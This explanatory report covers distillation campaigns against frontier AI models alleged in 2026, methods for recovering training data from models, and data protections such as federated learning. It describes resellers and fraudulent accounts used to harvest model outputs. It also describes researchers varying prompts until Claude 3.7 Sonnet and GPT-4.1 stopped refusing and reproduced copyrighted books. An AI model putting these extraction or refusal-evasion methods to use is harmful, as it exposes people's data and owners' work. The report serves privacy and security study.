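The expert's figure is too high, since a specialist would write a short solution rather than ten pages of trial and error. Even so, the expert costs at least 60 times as much as the model, and probably far more for difficult subjects. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also attributes distillation's popularity to this difference in cost. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and describes hiring people for this work as expensive, slow and annoying. He adds that Western developers do something comparable when they pay companies such as Mercor for experts' written reasoning,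 except that the reasoning comes from people instead of a model.

The thief still needs suitable inputs. For a language model, these are prompts, the questions and tasks to send it. In the post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert), a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, considers prompts the hardest part of the work. Good prompts are especially scarce if they have to come with a reinforcement-learning environment. To that extent, the argument about in-distribution data also applies here.

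However, a company with its own chatbot receives realistic prompts from its users every day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to its model Claude and trained on the replies. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, so if the allegation is true, users' confidential data went to a second company without their knowledge. A developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a leading model, which supply both the prompts and the answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such purchases are hard to prevent, because the people in the conversations were legitimate customers.

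The answers also omit information that would help the copier. In the original, technical sense of distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial interfaces do not reveal those, so the copier has to train on the text alone. Many developers also hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary of it. Lambert thinks that fine-tuning data without the reasoning would be very hard to learn from, which explains why copiers go to such trouble to get the reasoning.

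### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with those of unrelated customers.

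Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The three campaigns differed greatly in size and purpose. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and act as a reward model by grading responses against a set of criteria. Moonshot AI targeted programming, data analysis and tool use, and later Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax targeted programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

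The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Anthropic then made two larger accusations against Alibaba, the first in a letter of 10 June and the second in its September report on misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the letter.

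| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June, for 22 April to 5 June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| September, for May to July | Alibaba | over 151 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. The September figure alone is more than nine times the total for February. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models.

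Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues in the February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits. It published its conclusions and some examples, but not the records that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American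 models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies claim that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies have a stake in the matter because their government is competing with China over AI.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve models came out after that, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so R1 as first released cannot have been trained on their answers.

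The agencies may have meant the whole V3 series, which DeepSeek kept updating until late 2025. That would explain the later models on the list, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could still have taken answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but the error makes the list poor evidence of how DeepSeek made the model that became famous for its low cost.

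The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired through distillation. If they mean the price DeepSeek paid, the omitted amount may be small, since ten billion tokens would cost $250,000 at the price assumed above. But they may mean what the data would have cost to make without an American model, which could be many times the published figure.

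The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, according to its report *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s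 Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence.

That complaint is largely fair from the public's standpoint, because the agencies list companies, models and dates without showing how they know. But in its reply, the ministry mostly defends distillation in general and does not address the fraudulent accounts.

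The charge of double standards has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so anyone can run it on their own computers to generate data, without using false accounts.

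### How much the copied answers contribute

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Scale alone is weak evidence, because a company can collect far more answers than it manages to learn from.

Lambert estimated how useful the exchanges in the February figures could have been in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on a new model, and thought they were probably a small team's experiment. For Moonshot AI and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve the late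 stages of training, but not that it was crucial to the companies' success. He also pointed out that learning from another model's answers is harder than it sounds and sometimes makes the student model worse.

At $25 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $4–10 million, while model makers paid Mercor about $560 million in six months. The copied answers replace only part of what Mercor sells, but the difference in price helps explain why a company would take the risk.

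When DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on R1's outputs, the student scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. A student with only 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, so a model's size limits how much it can learn this way. Epoch AI found that the computing saved by distillation also depended on the test. For the larger students, the saving was several-fold on a set of difficult science questions and over a hundredfold on an easier set of mathematics problems.

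Companies want a model that is good at most things, and there is less evidence about how much distillation helps with that. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. It treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed to the model. Overall, it guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. Many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the computing of their largest American rivals. If distillation cut the computing they needed to a third, they would still be behind by a factor of more than three.

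The main reason to expect a limited effect is that distilled answers cannot replace the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. They are useful for fine-tuning, where they give a model its first grasp of how to reason about a kind of problem. But Beren and Lambert both argue that reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a leading model's performance. A developer therefore still has to build the simulated tasks, write scoring rules that the model can't cheat, and pay for the computing. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that even the fine-tuning step is optional when it trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any example traces. That version learned to reason, though it was less efficient and behaved a little oddly.

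However, Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, which is part of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DeepSeek did this too little to matter, and that a top model would be too expensive to use regularly as a grader.

The agencies' advisory claims that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert considers this unlikely because Fable 5 appeared too late to have much influence on Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which makes it more plausible that someone collected such data but doesn't establish whether it reached Kimi K3 in time. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble using the newest ones.

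Anthropic, however, reports that distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It has not published the size of these gains. Its result could also be consistent with Lambert's view, because he agrees that copied answers can help a great deal when a developer moves into a subject where its model is weak. The effect is likely to be smaller on a model that is already good and will go through months of further training.

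A model trained on another model's answers sometimes surpasses it. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than Claude Opus, the larger Anthropic model from which he believes much of Sonnet's ability came. Some American officials, however, treat copying as a limit on how good the copier's model can become. The Associated Press quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese developers distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us".

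Beren does not expect Chinese progress to slow much if American developers stop the copying altogether, because China has plenty of experts who could write the same kind of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback. Independent companies would suffer most because they would have to start paying people for the answers, whereas large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data from their own products.

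## Can the training data be recovered from the model?

An attacker can usually recover only a small part of the training data. Models memorize some training examples well enough to reproduce them, and an attacker can sometimes work out that a particular record was in the training set. One such disclosure can be serious for the person in the record, but a competitor who wants to avoid paying for the data needs far more. Researchers have come closest to recovering that much with openly released language models, from which they extracted a usable substitute for the fine-tuning data.

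### Why models memorise

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on every example. If many examples share a pattern, learning it lowers the loss on all of them. Most broken wrists look alike, so the hospital's model can learn to recognise them without retaining any one patient's image. But an X-ray of a patient with a rare bone disease may look like nothing else in the set, and then the model can only lower its loss on that X-ray by learning details of the image.

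Research cited by Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* suggests that a model may have to memorise some training examples to be as accurate as possible on new ones. Neural networks also have more than enough capacity to memorise, since they can learn a dataset perfectly even when its labels are random and there is no pattern to find.

Repetition also leads to memorisation, because each repeat further lowers the loss on the same text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete a few passages of one, *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In those passages the book quotes famous texts, including the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4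 had very probably been trained on from other sources.

Larger models generally memorise more. Cooper and colleagues found that the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised most of the same book, while the version with 8 billion had memorised much less. But the larger Llama model reproduced slightly less of the novel *Sandman Slim* with high probability than Pythia, an older model with 12 billion weights.

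The risk also depends on the size of the dataset. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*), whereas a fine-tuning set may take up less than 1 gigabyte. Such a model cannot hold all of its pre-training text, but it can easily memorise a small fine-tuning set, which could expose any customers' records in that set. Removing duplicates reduces this risk, as does differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model.

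### Inferring an attribute or a typical example

Early attacks recovered only limited information about the training data, not whole records. In *model inversion*, an attacker uses a model to infer a hidden attribute of a person or construct a typical example of one of the model's classes.

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the idea with a medical example in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). Doctors can use a model to choose a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from the patient's background and genes. The researchers worked backwards, using the model and what they knew about a patient to look for the genetic variants that best fitted the dose. They could predict some of the patient's genetic markers this way.

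This reveals private information, but it is not quite a leak of training data. The right dose depends on a patient's genes, so an attacker could make the same inference about someone whose record was never in the training set.

A typical example of a class may reveal just as little about individuals. The image that the hospital's model scores highest as a fracture would be a blend of many patients' wrists. But if a face-recognition model has one class for each person, a typical example of a person's class is a picture of that person.

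Attackers can also infer facts about a dataset as a whole. Carlini and colleagues mention that a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines could reveal whether the owner had patched the machines against two well-known processor flaws. Such facts might be useful to a competitor, but they can't replace the data.

### Was this record in the training set?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls this the most general form of leakage, and researchers often use it to test whether a model leaks at all.

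The simplest method is to guess that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The guesses were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the method should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training set. The rest had low loss because they were easy to classify. The method was reliable only at identifying photographs that had not been in the training set, which made up all of the 1% with the highest loss.

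To allow for easy and difficult records, Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker collects data similar to the original's and trains many "shadow" models on it, half of them with the record in question and half without. The attacker then checks which group the original model resembles more in how it treats that record:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}, \qquad \phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

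where

- $p$ is the probability that the original model gives to the record's correct label, and $\phi$ is the same number on a scale where the results roughly follow a bell curve;
- $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\phi$ among shadow models trained with the record;
- $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the same for shadow models trained without it;
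- $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation at the point $\phi$.

A large $\Lambda$ means that the record was probably in the training set. Suppose the hospital's model gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct label for an unusual X-ray, so that $\phi \approx 4.6$. Shadow models trained with this X-ray average 4.5, those trained without it average 1.5, and both standard deviations are 1. Then $\Lambda$ is about 120, which is strong evidence that the hospital used the X-ray. For an obvious fracture, the averages might be 5.0 and 4.5. The same probability of 0.99 then gives a $\Lambda$ of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. People with unusual records are therefore often the most exposed.

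*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that the test may no longer be the best possible if the results do not follow a bell curve.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers were wrong to measure an attack's success by its average accuracy. They compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is practically useless.

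They recommend reporting an attack's *true-positive rate*, the share of training records it correctly identifies, at a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of other records it wrongly flags. The second rate has to be very low because even a small one can produce far more false matches than true ones. For example, if 1,000 of a city's million residents are in a hospital's training set, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags about 10,000 people. Even if it also finds all 1,000 patients, only one in eleven of the people flagged is a patient.

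Now suppose the false-positive rate is 0.001% and the true-positive rate is 2.2%, the rates the likelihood-ratio attack achieved on CIFAR-10. The attack finds only 22 of the patients but wrongly flags 10 other people, so it is right about roughly two thirds of the people it flags.

The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles).

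| Dataset | Average accuracy, low-loss guess | Average accuracy, likelihood ratio | Members found at 0.1% false positives, low-loss guess | Members found at 0.1% false positives, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-100 the simple guess is right 78% of the time and still cannot confidently identify a single training record.

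The same problem affects an often-cited result on medical data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that predicted patients' procedures from records of stays in Texas hospitals. About two thirds of the records their attack flagged had been in the training set, compared with half for guessing. So the model leaked information about its patients. But when Carlini and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR-10, it found only 0.3% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The hospital result therefore doesn't establish that an attacker could be confident about any particular patient. The likelihood-ratio attack would probably do better.

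That attack is practical against a small model. Carlini and colleagues trained one shadow model for CIFAR-10 in six minutes, and the attack worked just as well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the original model's. An owner can run the same test before releasing a model, and people who suspect that someone used their data without permission can try it to gather evidence.

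### Membership inference on language models

Training even one large language model costs too much for most attackers, let alone dozens of shadow models. Researchers therefore tried cheaper attacks, but these often did no better than guessing. Some researchers reported more success, but their tests used texts written before the end of the model's training as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed just by telling old texts from new ones.

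Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the stronger attack would work. They trained over 4,000 language models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on web text and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models per target. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

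The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained once on each text, as is common in pre-training, and on the usual amount of text for their size. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest.

Repetition made training texts easier to detect. With a model of 44 million weights, one pass through the dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes through half of the dataset gave 0.744. With a model of 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones. Fine-tuning data comes last and developers may train on it several times, so it is probably easier to detect than pre-training text.

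The AUC is an average, so it has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues criticised. But Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be members of one training set. Of these, 713 were members, while guessing would have found about 500. An attacker would still have been wrong about more than a quarter of the most promising cases. Today's leading models are much larger than any of those tested, and the results may be different for them.

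### Making a model write out its training data

Training-data extraction recovers the text itself. An attacker who can detect that a text was in the training data may still be unable to extract it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to write the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

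Cooper and colleagues used a similar test to measure how much of a book a model had memorised. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking 100 tokens at each step. The first 50 tokens served as the prompt, and the researchers calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

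$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the passage. This number is tiny unless the model is very sure of every token. If it gave each correct token a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%, meaning that the model would write it out about once in a thousand attempts.

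The paper also tested novels published after the model's training, to check that the model could not reach this threshold by luck. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages in one of these novels had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion, far below the threshold.

On average, the models had memorised very little. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most, but it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3. Memorisation varied widely between books, though, and the same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives the share of two other books that each model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%.

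| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

This method measures what is in the weights, which a thief could not always extract, because the researchers prompted the model with real text from every part of the book and a thief would not have that text. With *Harry Potter*, though, they needed only the first few words of the first chapter to make Llama 3.1 70B write out nearly the whole book.

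Commercial services add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many variations of the request. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best attempts had the following results:

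| Model | Variations tried | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank the services by safety. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models are now more than a year old. The researchers warned the companies in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the services.

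These results are of little use to someone who wants to save money on data. Extracting the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost several times as much as buying it. Models memorise famous books so well partly because copies and quotations of them are so common, which also makes the books easy to obtain. A confidential report that appears once in a huge pre-training set has no such copies to help the model memorise it.

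### Extracting the data of late training

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that openly released models readily reproduce some of the data used late in their training, which is often the most expensive data. Their method uses the special formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. Developers usually introduce this formatting only after pre-training, so a model associates it with fine-tuning data. When the researchers gave a model the formatting without a question, it wrote its own question and answered it.

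They generated a million such samples from Olmo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and searched Olmo 2's public fine-tuning set of 939,000 examples for the closest match to each. Few samples were exact copies, but many had the same content with small changes. For example, one was a mathematics question from the training set with different multiple-choice options. Letter by letter, the two versions were 70% alike, below the usual 90% threshold for memorisation. The researchers instead used a model that compares meanings, which scored the pair 0.986 out of 1. They estimate that comparing letters misses at least nine tenths of what an attacker can extract.

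They then tested whether the extracted data was useful. They fine-tuned a smaller Olmo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples, after some filtering, and compared it with one fine-tuned on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
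| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

A model trained on the extracted data did about as well on most tests as one trained on the original data, with a large gap only in following instructions. The researchers repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained a model on 57,000 mathematics problems, extracted new problems and answers from it, and used those to train a second model. The second model did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests.

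These results do not mean that the researchers recovered most of the dataset. A capable model can write good questions and answers that it never saw in training, and training another model on those, which is called distillation, could explain much of the performance without any memorisation. In a smaller sample, the average closest match scored 0.892, below Barbero and colleagues' 0.95 threshold for memorisation. They also found that some training examples were much more exposed than others, particularly if similar ones had appeared earlier in training. An expert's original work would be less likely to have such near-copies.

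This distinction hardly matters to a thief who only wants a good model, but it matters a great deal to the owner of confidential records, because an invented complaint in the style of real ones harms nobody.

### What a thief gains by holding the weights

Barbero and colleagues' method does not work directly on a closed model, because the provider adds the formatting itself and customers can't send it alone. The researchers think an attacker might find a way to imitate the formatting, but this would be harder. Someone with the weights doesn't face this obstacle, because they control the whole input.

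A thief who has the weights can also calculate the exact probability that the model will reproduce a given passage by running the model once. A customer of a service that returns only text would have to send thousands of requests to find out whether the model reproduces the passage once in a thousand attempts. The thief also avoids the provider's filters.

If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, as many companies do, the thief can also compare the two sets of weights. Morris and colleagues used the difference to search for data that would have the same effect as the original. They took a large collection of public texts and scored each text $x$ by

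$$s(x) = u(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the public model's weights, $\theta_f$ for the fine-tuned model's weights, and $u(x)$ for the change that a training step on $x$ would make. The score is high if training on the text would move the weights in the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. The highest-scoring texts tend to resemble one another, so the method adds texts one at a time and looks for a set whose combined effect points the right way.

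In their classification tests, Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, used the fine-tuned model to label them, and trained a new model on the labeled passages. The table compares the new model's accuracy with that of models trained on randomly selected passages and models trained on the real data.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
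| News articles, 4 topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Most descriptions of the method quote its result on news articles, but it was much less effective on the other two tasks. The selected passages were also hardly more similar to the real data than random ones. For the news articles, vocabulary overlap rose only from 82% to 85%. The method therefore finds a partial replacement for the data and does not reveal what the original records contained.

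Other researchers have tried to recreate training images directly from the weights of image networks. Their methods change an image gradually until it fits the weights. Morris and colleagues explain that this does not work for text, because one token cannot change gradually into another.

More recently, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave the language model Claude a more limited task. Claude had to examine the weights of a small language model's middle layers, without running them, and name the kind of text the small model was trained on. Even perfect answers would reveal only the type of data, which a thief with the complete model can usually find out by using it.

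### How much of a costly dataset comes back

The hospital's fracture detector is a poor source of X-rays because it outputs only a probability. Anyone who already has the weights and a patient's image may be able to tell whether that patient was in the training set. A competitor who needs 200,000 scans still has to find them elsewhere, but can use the model to label them.

More training data can be recovered from language models, because they generate the same kind of material they were trained on. A thief who has the weights can probably generate a good substitute for much of the fine-tuning data, and perhaps for the problems and answers used in reinforcement learning. The thief would still lack the software for the simulated tasks, which runs outside the model. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 0.6% of Books3, which suggests that a thief would recover almost none of the value of the pre-training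 text.

A low rate of memorisation can still expose many people. If a model memorised 0.6% of a million patients' letters, strangers could read 6,000 of them, even though a competitor could not recover the other 994,000.

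## How can the data be kept secret before, during and after training?

Ordinary security can keep most outsiders away from a stored dataset, but software has to read the data during training, and the finished model may still reveal some of it. Differential privacy is the strongest protection against such leaks because it limits what anyone can learn about a single record. It usually makes the model worse and does not stop a competitor from copying what the model learned from all the records together.

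### Before training

Collecting less data leaves less for a thief to steal. This precaution, called data minimisation, is one of several in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The hospital, for example, might crop its X-rays to the bone in question and remove the patients' names before the radiologists mark them. *AI Data Security* also advises owners to sort data by sensitivity, limit who has access to it, encrypt it and securely erase old drives.

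The agencies also suggest masking, which replaces real details with realistic but invented ones. Masking alone is weak protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies to support the claim that simple anonymisation is not enough. A letter without a name can still identify a patient if it mentions a rare disease, an age and a small town.

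Much of the agencies' guidance concerns unreliable suppliers, malicious changes to the data, and data that gradually stops matching the real world, rather than theft. They recommend digital signatures and a permanent log of every change, which help expose tampering but not copying, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. To notice copying, the owner also has to log who reads the data and look for unusual activity, such as one account downloading the whole archive.

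Dividing the work among several suppliers, an obvious precaution after the Mercor breach, helps less than it seems to. If each supplier has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, an owner with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything. If four suppliers each hold a quarter of the data and their breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 19%. On average, the owner loses 5% of the data either way.

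Splitting the data between companies helps when the parts are worth much less separately, for example when one company writes the tasks and another writes the scoring rules. It does little to protect patients, because each record is just as sensitive in a quarter of the archive as in the whole. Splitting also protects less when one attack can reach several companies, as the malicious code in LiteLLM reached thousands at once.

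Removing duplicates before training also helps, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Software can find exact copies but may miss a passage that one document quotes from another. Developers also repeat their best documents on purpose. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model of that name, mentions documents that could appear up to seven times in the training data. Removing duplicates also does not protect a unique record, such as the X-ray of a patient with a rare bone disease.

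### Training without pooling the data

Owners who want to train a model together would normally have to put their data in one place. *Federated learning* avoids this by sending the model to the data. A coordinator gives each participant the current weights. Each participant uses its own records to compute a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each weight, and sends back only the gradient. The coordinator averages the gradients and uses the result in an ordinary training step. They repeat this until the model is good enough.

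Pharmaceutical companies have used federated learning on data that is very expensive to produce. According to the Russian business site Инк, five of them fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 confidential structures. OpenFold3 is an open model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. One participant estimated that the main public database might contain only about 10,000 structures with drug-like molecules. Apheris, the company that runs the network, reports in *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* that the share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%. No company did as well with its own data alone. The work has not yet gone through peer review, and independent researchers cannot freely test the model.

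This arrangement works like a licence, because each company benefits from its rivals' data without receiving it, and so has less reason to steal it. The network's next project trains a model to predict how tightly molecules bind, and every partner will again receive the finished model. A dishonest partner could then search the weights for traces of the others' data.

### What shared updates reveal

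The gradients can leak much more than the finished model does. Many language models have a separate row of input weights for each token, and training on a text changes only the rows for tokens in that text. The gradient therefore reveals which words the text contains, but not their order.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed how one participant can recover whole sentences from the others. The attacker can calculate the average gradient $G$ from the change in the weights, which the coordinator sends to everyone. With $c$ participants, removing the attacker's own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$ leaves the average of the others:

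$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

Suppose there are three participants, the average for one weight is 4, and the attacker contributed 1. The other two then averaged 5.5.

The attacker uses $R$ to work out which tokens the others used and assembles them into possible sentences with the language model's help. The attacker then calculates the gradient each sentence would have produced and checks whether it fits $R$. After subtracting the gradients of the confirmed sentences, the attacker searches again, because the remaining sentences are easier to distinguish.

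The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word, and every sentence it reported was genuine. Existing methods recovered none when the participants' texts contained this many tokens. The researchers assumed conditions that favoured the attacker, since each participant contributed a plain gradient from a single training step, with no noise added.

Secure aggregation is a common defence that uses cryptography to let the coordinator see only the sum of the gradients. It would not stop this attack, because the attacker needs only the sum.

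### Training inside protected hardware

Google has for years trained models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, by federated learning, which keeps what people type on their phones (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). But Suliman and Leith argued in a 2023 paper that federated learning was not private for Gboard's next-word prediction. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) cites their paper and proposes a new design.

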